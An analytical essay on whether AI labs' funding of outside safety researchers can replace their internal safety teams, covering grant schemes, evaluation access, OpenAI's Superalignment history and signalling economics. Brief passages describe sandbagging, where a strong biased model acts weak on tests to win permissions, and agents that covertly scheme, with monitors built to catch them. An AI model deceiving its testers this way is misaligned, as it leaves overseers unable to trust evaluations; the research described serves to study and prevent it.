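# Whether funding outside researchers can replace safety teams inside AI companies

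## Outside funding, internal capacity and three kinds of substitution

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. Labs employ people to work on AI safety, which aims to prevent serious harm from these models, whether because people misuse them or because the models act against their developers' intentions. Labs also support safety research by people they do not employ, including university groups, nonprofits, small firms and early-career researchers. Outside funding here means that support, which may be money, free use of a model or computing power. People disagree about whether outside funding can replace the labs' own safety teams, and whether labs that provide it keep those teams smaller than they otherwise would.

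In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, checked whether seven AI developers mentored or funded outside safety researchers. It found some support at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and none at DeepSeek, Meta, xAI or Zhipu AI.

### Forms of outside support

Model credits keep the researcher furthest from the lab. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives researchers up to $1,000 in credits, valid for 12 months, to use on any of the company's publicly available models. Like customers, researchers use the models through the API (the channel by which software sends requests to a model) and are bound by the same usage policies. A safety researcher who loses access because their tests look like abuse has to appeal through the help centre. Anthropic runs a similar scheme, which also excludes nonpublic and experimental models.

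A grant pays for a project, often one the applicant proposed. OpenAI's funding for the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute, is a current example. A grant does not by itself give the recipient access inside the company. Unless the company agrees to provide more access, the recipient works with public models or with open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download, inspect and retrain.

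Donors can also pool their money and let a manager choose the projects. The AI Safety Fund, which dates from late 2023 and holds a little over $10 million, works this way. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI paid in as founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry association, alongside philanthropic donors such as Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. The Meridian Institute, an outside body, managed the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was winding down. The forum has managed the fund directly since then. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) names 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, who share more than $5 million, an average of over $450,000 each. One of them, the evaluation group Apollo Research, is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme, meaning that they covertly work against their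 developers. Another, at the University of Toronto, is studying how sanctions regulate groups of interacting AI systems. The forum does not break the total down by donor, so the size of the fund is a poor guide to how much the labs gave.

Fellowships bring researchers into regular contact with lab staff. Fellows in Anthropic's 2026 cohorts receive $3,850 a week for four months and about $15,000 a month for computing, or roughly $125,000 each, excluding the mentor's time. OpenAI also has a programme, the OpenAI Safety Fellowship. Anthropic's fellows mainly use open-source models and public APIs, so they have more contact with staff than with secret models. Fellows choose among projects pitched by mentors, so the lab's priorities limit the questions they can study. Some of the results reach products. Anthropic says one fellow's method for blocking new jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past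 its safeguards) after seeing only a few attacks became a key part of the protections on its deployed models.

The same programme is also a recruiting channel. More than 200 people have passed through it since early 2025, and over 35% of past fellows went on to work full-time on safety at Anthropic. Some of the money spent on outside researchers therefore helps staff the internal team. A newer scheme, the Anthropic Residency, is even closer to employment. Anthropic pays established scientists and engineers to work with frontier models for up to six months, at an annual rate of $350,000 to $500,000.

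Under an evaluation contract, a lab has outsiders test a particular model, usually before release, and supplies what the test requires. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out that company's terms. Assessors sign a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI offers all of them compensation, in cash or model use, that never depends on the result. They may get early checkpoints (saved versions of a model from before its release), versions without the usual safeguards, and sometimes the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the company provided the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, raw chains of thought and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR's arrangement is only loosely a "paid contract" because, according to *How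 we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR declines compensation for this work and takes only access and tokens, the units labs use to meter model use.

An embedded assessor, a member of an outside evaluation group who works inside the lab, comes closest to an employee's position. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that a team of six will spend four months within OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026), from the nonprofit Transluce, describes a six-week stay starting in early December 2026. Transluce's staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, transcripts from earlier training runs, and some of the company's own alignment tests. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. The level of access varies considerably between these arrangements. Anthropic's *An update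 on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the access it has begun to give a METR team as employee-like, while Transluce warns that its own access at OpenAI is not comparable.

| Form | What the researcher receives | Models within reach | Say over the lab's decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model credits | About $1,000 of free use | Public models | None |
| Grant from one lab | Money for a project | Public and open-weight models, unless the lab agrees to more | None |
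| Grant from a pooled fund | Money for a project that the fund's manager selects | As above | None |
| Fellowship | Stipend, computing power, a mentor | Mostly public and open-weight models | Indirect, if the mentor's team takes up the work |
| Evaluation contract | Payment or free use, early versions of a model | Selected unreleased models, sometimes without safeguards | Advice, often before release |
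| Embedded assessor | Workspace, devices, computing power; sometimes no payment | Selected internal models, records and staff | Advice, with a route to senior management |

No outsider in these examples has a vote on whether a model ships, and the assessors know this. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published nearly seven weeks before the group announced its own pilot, warns that embedded evaluations may accomplish little if the findings have little influence on the lab's decisions.

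### Research grants and evaluation contracts

The debate often confuses the top half of that table with the bottom half, and many of its arguments go wrong as a result. A research grant pays for work on a general question, such as whether one AI system can reliably detect another's deception. The answer may take years, may be negative or may never come, but any answer belongs to the whole field. An evaluation contract pays for a judgement on one model by a certain date. The legal forms reflect this difference. In the excerpts OpenAI has published from its agreements, the assessor is a "Supplier", its work counts as confidential information, and any publication needs the company's prior written approval.

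METR's tests of unreleased models are therefore a poor argument for research grants, because that access comes with evaluation work and a mathematician with a grant will probably never get it. Similarly, a lab's right to approve what its testers publish is a fair complaint about testing, but it doesn't show whether a professor with a grant is free to publish.

Outside funding and internal safety work support each other. The AI Safety Fund helped pay for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions by the nonprofit SecureBio that bears on whether a model could help someone do dangerous work with viruses. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* (2025) reports that the test has been completed. Testers have since applied it to particular models, and OpenAI now lists it among the outside evaluations that supplement its own.

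### What a lab has inside

Internal safety capacity means a lab's safety staff and the computing power, model access and authority they have. Headcount is the easiest part for outsiders to estimate, but it can mislead, because a large team without the other three is not much better placed than a university department.

Most of the safety staff's work recurs with every model. Some develop training methods. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6, a family of models from mid-2026, to refuse to help with prohibited cyberattacks even when users disguise what they want. Others watch the model in use. For the same release, OpenAI lists real-time checks as the model generates an answer, signals from user accounts, monitoring and enforcement. Anthropic has separate teams for Alignment Science, Alignment Training and Alignment Stress-Testing.

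Before a release, staff test the model and write up the results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company treated all three models in that family as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but judged that none reached that level in AI self-improvement. "High" is OpenAI's internal category for abilities that call for extra protection. Based on these labels, the company fitted safeguards to each model's profile. Authority here means the power to make the company act on such a finding, by adding a safeguard, changing the training or holding the model back.

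Labs also write risk reports, longer documents that argue how much danger their models pose and why. Outside reviewers depend on material that people inside the company must write first. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what METR used to review the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about AI systems automating research: a version with five passages that the public did not see, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and replies to more than two dozen questions.

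Safety teams inside AI companies have access and computing power that outside researchers may lack. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI on what its own researchers use and its embedded assessors may partly share: checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, documentation, and conversations with the engineers who did the work. For the launch of its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make the model by retraining it, so its staff retrained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. OpenAI judged that few groups outside the major labs had the infrastructure and expertise to repeat this, so it asked outside assessors to criticise the method instead. They did so over several weeks, and their comments changed the final procedure.

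### Three ways to substitute

To ask whether outside funding replaces an internal team is to ask several things at once, and the answers need not agree.

Functional substitution occurs when outside research does a job that an internal team would otherwise have done, so the team can stop doing it. An outside group running a biology test in place of the lab's staff would be an example. The gpt-oss review does not qualify, because OpenAI's staff still had to run the whole experiment.

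Budgetary substitution occurs when a lab's spending on outside research leads it to spend less on safety work inside the company. The substitution can be partial. If a $1 million grant causes the lab to cut $300,000 from internal safety work, total safety spending still rises by $700,000. The cut should be measured against what the lab would have spent internally without the grant, rather than against last year's budget, because a fast-growing company's internal budget can rise every year and still be lower than it would have been.

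Reputational substitution occurs when outside grants earn a lab the approval that internal safety work would have earned, at lower cost. This could happen through company assessments such as the Future of Life Institute's in 2025, which recorded credits, mentoring and grants for outsiders and had reviewers grade the companies. That assessment also recorded much else, including risk assessment and safety frameworks, so a lab could hardly have earned a good grade with grants alone. Journalists and legislators, who have less time than the reviewers, may be easier to satisfy.

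A hypothetical case shows that one kind of substitution can occur without the other two. Suppose a lab gives a university group $1 million to study why small open-weight models flatter their users. The lab's safety team was never going to run this study, and the results will not show whether next month's model is fit for release. The team still has all its own work to do, so there is no functional substitution. There is no budgetary substitution either, because the money comes from the company's charitable budget and the team gets the same staff and computing power it would have had without the grant. But the lab announces the grant, newspapers report it, and when a legislator asks what the company is doing about safety, an executive describes the professor's project. The legislator is satisfied and does not ask about the internal team. The lab has received credit for safety work in return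 for $1 million, which would employ one senior researcher for two to three years at the rates Anthropic pays its residents.

The case is worse if the $1 million comes out of the safety team's computing budget. The lab has then replaced internal spending in full but none of the internal work, and its next model gets less testing than it would have had. If the university group instead takes over a test that the lab's staff used to run, and the team's budget stays the same, the substitution is functional but not budgetary, and the staff have time for something else. The lab could issue much the same press release in all of these cases.

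Supporters of outside funding argue that it pays for skills and independent judgement that labs cannot develop among their own employees. Critics reply that the grants cost the labs little, bring them credit, and replace internal teams that would have had access to the models and a say over their release. A third view is that outside funding and internal teams are complements, each making the other more valuable, so outside research benefits only a lab whose own safety team is strong enough to use it.

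## The case for paying outside researchers

In February 2026 OpenAI, which has its own safety staff, gave $7.5 million to the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project to support outside research on alignment, which is work on making AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that labs "do not retain a comparative advantage" in many kinds of useful inquiry. It proposes that labs do the research that depends on frontier models and large amounts of computing power, while outsiders do conceptual, theoretical and exploratory work, including work that suits no company's plans.

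In economics, a team has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less of its other work to do that task than another team would, even if the other team is better at the task.

Suppose a lab's safety team can finish either 12 experiments on frontier models or 6 theory papers in a year. A university team, with weaker models and less computing power, can finish 2 experiments or 4 papers. The lab is better at both, but it gives up two experiments for each paper it writes, while the university team gives up only half of one. If the lab writes four papers itself, it has a third of the year left, enough for four experiments, and the university team adds two. If the university team writes the four papers instead, the lab has time for all 12 experiments, so the field gets the same number of papers and twice as many experiments.

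A lab can gain by paying outside theorists even if its own staff are better at theory. OpenAI offers no numbers on this, and the argument holds only if outsiders can do useful safety research without much help from a lab.

Research on AI debate is a good example. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and co-authors proposed that two AI models argue for opposite answers to a question while a human who could not work out the answer alone judges which side has proved its case. Most of the theory since then is about which debater wins when the judge's standards are known. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, asked whether the models can learn the right answers from the judge's verdicts. They proved that in some cases competing debaters never learn, while cooperating debaters learn after a fixed number of mistakes.

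They also proved that a judge's wrong verdicts can cause debaters to make many more mistakes while learning. Some problems that the debaters could learn with 10 mistakes under a perfect judge lead to something like 1,000 mistakes when the judge gives 100 wrong verdicts. In the standard version of this kind of learning, where the learner is shown the answers directly, 100 wrong answers would add not much more than 100 mistakes. This result would be useful to a lab that planned to train its models by debate, and the proof required no access to any lab's models. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) is also useful to labs and required no such access. It uses complexity theory (the study of how much computation a problem takes) to show when a single AI can prove its answer to a weaker checker without an opponent.

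### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project funds this sort of research. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million from backers that included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million, of which OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, or about a fifth.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how the institute chose the first recipients. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It assessed them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. Its staff helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 succeeded. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and an even split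 of the £27 million would give each project £450,000. Recipients may also get computing power and an AISI researcher to discuss ideas with.

OpenAI says its money did not influence which projects UK AISI chose and only let the institute fund more of those it had already vetted. That strengthens the case for outside funding, because a lab that picked the projects itself would probably favor ones close to its own plans. The fund covers fields including complexity theory, economics, cognitive science and cryptography, and UK AISI says it deliberately chose areas it thinks the AI safety community underrates. One grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Another grant supports Benjamin Van Roy's mathematical model of how training could produce a catastrophically misaligned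 system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.

Some of the grant recipients have begun to publish. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT received a grant to apply mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people whose aims and knowledge the rule-maker cannot see. With Andrew Koh, who lists both Columbia and Google DeepMind as affiliations, they wrote a preliminary paper, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026). It examines, among other things, sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

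In the model, a developer tests an AI and then decides which actions to permit. The developer wants the AI's action *a* to match the state of the world *θ*, and loses (*a* − *θ*)² when it doesn't. The AI has a bias *b* and loses (*a* − *θ* − *b*)², so it prefers the action *θ* + *b*. The developer knows neither the AI's bias nor its ability. In a test, an AI can appear weaker than it is, but not stronger.

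The outcome depends on whether stronger AIs are more or less biased. If they are less biased, the developer does as well as if it had known each AI's bias and ability from the start, because the most biased AIs are too weak to pass the tests required for wider permissions. If stronger AIs are more biased, the tests don't help, because a strong, biased AI will act weak to get the permissions meant for weaker, less biased ones. The developer can then do no better than give every AI the same permissions.

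Labs base deployment decisions partly on test results, so this is relevant to them. Bergemann and his co-authors call their setting oversimplified and hope it will lead to empirical work. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) cited the paper within the month, so other theorists have noticed it, but a citation doesn't show that any lab has changed how it tests its models.

The fund has also paid for experiments. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined a method in which developers, before training a model to act as an assistant, train it on many documents about the rules or values it should have. Developers hope the model will later apply those values in situations that nobody demonstrated.

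The researchers used open-weight models of up to 110 billion parameters and invented a dispatcher who decides which ship to send on a trading run. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit, and others on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In later cases where the motives conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the training examples with ones that favoured profit, the figure fell to 13%, though in conversation the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

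The method also taught rules poorly when the later training left them out. Two of the charter's seven rules appeared in the documents but not in the examples. Training on the documents raised the largest model's compliance with those two rules from 19% to 53%. Baines and colleagues conclude that the public evidence does not justify confidence that the method can solve the hardest problems in alignment. They add that the labs' versions may well differ from theirs, which they had to base on public information. A lab could repeat the test on its own models, but outsiders would not know whether it had.

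Some of the recipients' published work did not depend on the grant. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are using their award to study a way of training models that makes the result easier to predict. Part of the project builds on Silverstein's paper *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026), which came out in January, before the award, and acknowledges funding from two Simons programmes. The researchers already had their ideas and some funding, though the grant may let them test those ideas on a larger scale.

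When the institute announced the first awards, it said applications for a second round would open in the summer of 2026. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was unlikely that year, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. The notice gives no reason. In June, Irving, who was the institute's chief scientist, and others from the team that ran the fund had founded Resolution, an alignment research nonprofit, but the timing may be a coincidence. Whatever the reason, a single round of grants is an awkward way to support theory that may take a decade, and a university can't plan a research group around it.

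### Problems that no single lab owns

Google DeepMind announced a fund of its own on 11 June 2026, with the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the British research agency ARIA. The fund offers up to $10 million for research on what happens when millions of AI agents from different organisations negotiate and trade (Google DeepMind, *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, 2026). Applicants could propose realistic test environments such as virtual marketplaces, studies of how networks of agents become volatile, tests of the systems agents use to establish identity and reputation, or ways to monitor agents already in use. Applications closed on 8 August, and the funders expected to name the recipients in the autumn.

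For problems that arise between different companies' AI agents, the case for outside research depends on who benefits. If two companies' agents together cause a market to crash, neither company could have found the problem by testing only its own model. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* predicts that market forces will deal with some of these problems while others "fall through the gaps".

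Suppose a study costs $10 million and would be worth $4 million to each of five labs. No lab will pay for it alone, because it would lose $6 million. Together, the five would come out $10 million ahead. A shared fund would pay for the study, and if the researchers publish it, a sixth lab can use it for free. DeepMind had already published research on how agents interact, so in this case the outside money extends work on a subject the lab also studies.

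### What companies leave out

If AI companies neglected whole areas of safety, that would be a further reason to pay outside researchers who work on them. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared what companies and universities publish. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. They used an OpenAI model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they gave each institution partial credit. They also searched the titles and abstracts for words linked to risks in everyday use, such as misinformation, medicine, finance, persuasion and hallucination.

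Only 67 of the companies' 1,527 papers (4%) dealt with these subjects. The companies produced 8 papers on misinformation, while the universities produced 53. Six company papers were about behavioural risks such as flattery and persuasion, and no paper from either group studied the risk that people become addicted to chatbots or form relationships with them.

An earlier review by Delaney and colleagues, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), covered only technical research on models before their release. Strauss and colleagues reused some of the papers it collected and say their results broadly confirm its findings about what the companies focused on. In their own data, company research centred on training models to behave well and on testing them.

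These figures suggest that companies neglect some topics, but universities did little to fill the gap, with a share of only 6%. Safety and reliability also accounted for 16% of the companies' papers, compared with 12% of the universities'. A count of papers misses research the labs don't publish and papers that discuss flattery without using any of the chosen words.

The larger difficulty for supporters is that the funding is aimed at the wrong gaps. OpenAI wants outsiders to do theory, but Strauss and colleagues complain that companies already study models too much in isolation and give too little attention to what happens once people use them. A £500,000 grant to a complexity theorist would not fill that gap. Outsiders who wanted to study it would need the companies' records of how people use the products, so Strauss and colleagues ask for access to that data.

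### Different bets and the freedom to object

OpenAI also argues that outside research is insurance in case today's main methods stop working as models become more capable. The field would then need what the company calls "uncorrelated" work, which does not fail for the same reasons.

A set of long shots can be worth more than a set of better projects if the long shots differ enough from each other. Suppose a lab runs five projects that each have a 20% chance of success, but all rely on the same assumption, so they succeed or fail together. The chance that at least one succeeds is still 20%. If five outside projects each have only a 10% chance but fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

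Resolution's founders think that most safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all of them empirical, and that a theorist who joined a lab would find it hard not to get drawn into the lab's more urgent work. They worry that the same could happen in their own organisation, and plan to give research directors a good deal of autonomy.

But researchers with different employers can still make the same mistakes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, whose members often share funders, friends and homes, and where a few ideas can come to dominate. Irving himself used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind. For avoiding shared mistakes, a grant to an economist at Yale is better value than a fellowship at a lab, because the fellow works on a project that the lab's own staff proposed.

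Outside researchers can also say things that AI companies don't want to hear. Resolution gives this as one reason for staying outside the labs: "We might need to yell." If its researchers find only obstacles to aligning advanced AI, they want to be able to say so loudly. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff scrutinized research there for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Professors don't face such review, although those who hope for another grant from a lab have some reason to avoid offending it.

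### Slow and short of computing power

The usual objection is that universities can't keep up. Adam Gleave, founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that academic computer science is not structured to support training a frontier model, which in 2025 took over 100,000 specialised chips and a large team of expensive engineers. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Awarding grants also takes time. The Alignment Project opened in July 2025 and did not name its first recipients until the following February.

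This is a good objection to relying on a university for anything a lab needs before its next release. It hardly applies to theory, since a proof about fallible judges will still hold when the next model comes out. It applies partly to experiments. Many university departments can't afford to retrain an open-weight model with 110 billion parameters, but a grant can cover the computing. Thinking Machines, which publishes open-weight models, offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on such models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Outside researchers with small budgets have also made important discoveries, such as emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general.

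Some supporters of outside research accept the complaint about speed and have chosen to work outside universities as well as labs. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* contrasts the "academic speed" of much existing research with the pace of the labs. The grant took six weeks to arrange and provides $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, quoted in Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026), called it the philanthropy's largest grant for technical AI safety so far. Resolution aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, and Coefficient Giving is initially its only funder. The grant is more than 20 times what OpenAI gave the Alignment Project, so the best-equipped outside research does not depend on a lab's donations.

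Resolution's plans also expose a weakness in OpenAI's division of labour, which rests on the idea that theory doesn't need a frontier model. Resolution expects AI models to do a growing share of the theory, and it warns that labs may not share their strongest models with outside groups, at least those with poor security. In the example of the two teams, the university gives up half an experiment for each paper it writes. If an unreleased model let the lab's team write more than 24 papers a year, while its experiments stayed at 12, the lab would give up less than half an experiment per paper. The lab would then have the comparative advantage in theory. How soon this happens depends on how much stronger the models labs give their own staff become than the ones they share with outside theorists.

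### Whether the lab does its own part

Even a perfect division of labour doesn't guarantee that the lab will do its share. In the example, the lab gained because its team used the time it saved to run eight more experiments. Suppose the lab had instead responded to the grant by cutting its safety team by two-thirds. The university would still write four papers, but the lab would finish only four experiments, fewer than the six the two teams managed when the lab wrote the papers itself.

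OpenAI says that it invests heavily in internal safety research and that responsible development requires significant safety work closely tied to building and releasing models. If that is right, outside grants cannot replace the internal team, because a theorist at a university cannot do that work. The argument for paying outsiders therefore assumes that the lab's own safety team is well staffed. Checking this would require knowing how many people and how much computing power OpenAI devoted to safety before and after its grant, but the company gave an exact figure only for the grant itself.

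## The case that the grants are cheap gestures

Critics of outside funding doubt that the labs are doing their own share of safety work, and OpenAI is their main example. Between July 2023 and April 2026, the company promised its best-known alignment team a fifth of its computing power, failed to deliver it, closed that team and two others, and started three programs that paid outsiders. The critics see these programs as cheap gestures that made OpenAI look careful while it gave up more expensive internal work.

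### From Superalignment to the Safety Fellowship

OpenAI initially chose an internal team over outside funding. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had talked about endowing a prize, but over several meetings in the spring of 2023 he dropped the idea and argued for an internal team, according to a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Mowshowitz quotes the investigation at length in *OpenAI #16*.

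OpenAI announced the team, called Superalignment, that July. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. Its job was to find ways to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. OpenAI pledged it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Farrow and Marantz estimate that this compute was potentially worth more than $1 billion.

In December 2023 OpenAI, in partnership with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, also offered $10 million to outside researchers through its *Superalignment Fast Grants*. Academic labs, nonprofits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of it a stipend and half for computing and research. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised a reply within four weeks of the deadline.

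The grants covered the internal team's own research topics. The first topic listed was weak-to-strong generalisation, which concerns how a powerful model behaves when its supervisor is weaker. The team published experiments on that question the same month. At this stage the grants extended the team's work and did not replace it.

Meanwhile the team was short of chips. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They said the team got far less than 20% from the company's ordinary computing budget, which OpenAI reset every quarter, and that executives routinely refused its requests for more between budgets. Most of them said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, tried and failed to remove Altman. Sutskever never returned to work, so the team lost its only member with enough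 standing to win arguments over chips. Another source said the shortage went back to the team's first days. On either account, OpenAI was offering graduate students $75,000 each for computing and research at about the time it was refusing its own alignment team more chips.

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and Leike resigned two days later, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The company then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was closing their team and moving them to other jobs. The one-year student fellowships the team had created would still have been running when it closed.

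How badly OpenAI broke its promise depends on what the promise meant. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. Farrow and Marantz spoke to four people who had worked on the team or closely with it, and they put the real share at between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. A researcher on the team added that most of it was on the oldest chips. Under the first reading, the team got at most a tenth of what it was due. Under the second, it got at most two-fifths. Under the third, OpenAI was roughly on schedule when it closed the team. (The percentages don't have quite the same base, because the pledge covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023.)

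The third reading is hard to take seriously. Leike complained about the shortage to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. According to Farrow and Marantz, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

Later that month OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee, made up of Altman and three other directors, to make recommendations to the board about safety decisions. Fortune (2024) described it as a new team "with the same charge" as the old one, but it could not take over the research of 25 people.

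OpenAI closed two more teams after Superalignment. It dissolved AGI Readiness in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left, and Mission Alignment in February 2026, after 16 months. Only the Superalignment closure ended a large programme of technical research. AGI Readiness did mostly policy work, advising on how prepared OpenAI and the rest of the world were for AI systems as capable as people. OpenAI has described Mission Alignment as a support function that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission, though The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) calls it the successor to Superalignment. Critics often count all three as safety teams, which overstates the pattern.

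The New Yorker's investigation, published on 6 April 2026, also reported that OpenAI no longer listed safety among its most significant activities in its tax filings. When Farrow and Marantz asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction or a comparable disaster, an OpenAI representative replied that this was "not, like, a thing". According to Tech Brew, Altman told them that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

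Hours after the article appeared, OpenAI announced the Safety Fellowship. The call for applications describes a pilot for outside researchers, engineers and practitioners that runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 (OpenAI, 2026). Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing support and a mentor at OpenAI. They can work remotely or at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. The priority areas include safety evaluation, robustness, privacy, the oversight of AI agents and severe misuse. Each fellow should produce a paper, benchmark, dataset or something similar by the end. Fellows get API credits but no access to OpenAI's internal systems.

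OpenAI was due to notify the successful applicants by 25 July. It does not appear to have published a list, and no paper from the programme seems to be public yet. The fellowship has two months left, so the lack of papers is not evidence against the programme.

### What an observer can learn from a gesture

The cost of these programmes matters because outsiders can judge how careful a lab is only from what it does, and a careless lab will copy a careful one whenever it benefits from doing so. Economists call this a signalling problem. In the standard example, from Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), employers can learn something about an applicant from a degree only if degrees are harder to get for the people they don't want to hire.

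Suppose a reputation for supporting safety research is worth $20 million to any lab, because it makes recruiting easier and legislators friendlier. A careless lab, which places no value on the research itself, gains a net $12.5 million by making a $7.5 million grant. A careful lab gains more because it also values the research. Both labs make the grant, so outsiders can't tell from it which lab is careful.

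Now suppose a lab can earn the same reputation only by giving its safety team $1 billion of computing power, and anyone can check that the team got it. The careless lab would lose $980 million, so it doesn't try. A careful lab that thinks the research is worth $1 billion goes ahead, and observers can conclude that it is careful.

Real labs are less predictable than this, but the same reasoning works with probabilities. Suppose an observer thinks a lab is as likely to be careful as careless, and that 90% of careful labs and 80% of careless ones fund outside researchers. On seeing a grant, the observer should raise their estimate that the lab is careful from 50% to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53%. If only 10% of careless labs fund outside researchers, the estimate should rise to 90%.

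Even if grants are a cheap gesture, a lab's failure to make them can be informative. With the first set of numbers, a lab that funds no outsiders has only a one in three chance of being careful. On this view, observers should be more worried by the four developers for which the Future of Life Institute found no support for outside researchers in 2025 than reassured by OpenAI's grants.

OpenAI would give up computing power only when it delivered on the 20% pledge, so making the pledge was weaker evidence of commitment than it looked. Nobody outside the company could see how many chips the team had, and the terms were so loose that even the team couldn't say what it was owed. OpenAI still benefited from the pledge, which Leike told The New Yorker was "a pretty effective retention tool", meaning that it helped keep researchers at the company. Mowshowitz goes further and calls the whole project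 fake from the start. The evidence doesn't quite support that, since OpenAI employed the team for ten months and the team published research, but the pledge worked as an advertisement whether or not OpenAI ever meant to keep it.

Internal commitments are easy to announce and hard for outsiders to check, which is also a problem for critics who would prefer labs to spend on internal teams. An outside grant is small, but the recipient can say whether the money arrived. The UK AI Security Institute has named the 60 projects that the Alignment Project supports, and nobody has accused OpenAI of failing to pay its share. In 2023, a legislator who ignored the 20% pledge and counted only the money that outsiders received would have had a less flattering but more accurate view of OpenAI.

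A good signal doesn't have to cost a lot of money either. Letting outsiders inspect internal records does little harm to a lab with nothing to hide but hurts one whose records are embarrassing, so observers can learn something from which labs agree to it. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot of this kind with four outside groups. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, as Huo (2026) noted in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Restrictions weaken the signal because a careless lab can also agree to an inspection if it chooses which records the inspectors see.

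### How cheap the grants are

OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). That is about $4.5 million an hour, so its $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project equaled roughly an hour and 40 minutes of revenue.

The comparison is unfair to OpenAI in some ways. The company made the grant months earlier, when it was smaller, though even at its revenue for the third quarter of 2025, a little over a third as much, the grant comes to under five hours of revenue. Revenue also overstates what OpenAI could spare, since it had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the 2026 quarter. A critic could answer that OpenAI spent about $21 billion that quarter, and that the grant would cover about 48 minutes of that spending. Either way, a lab could have afforded the grant without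 caring about alignment at all.

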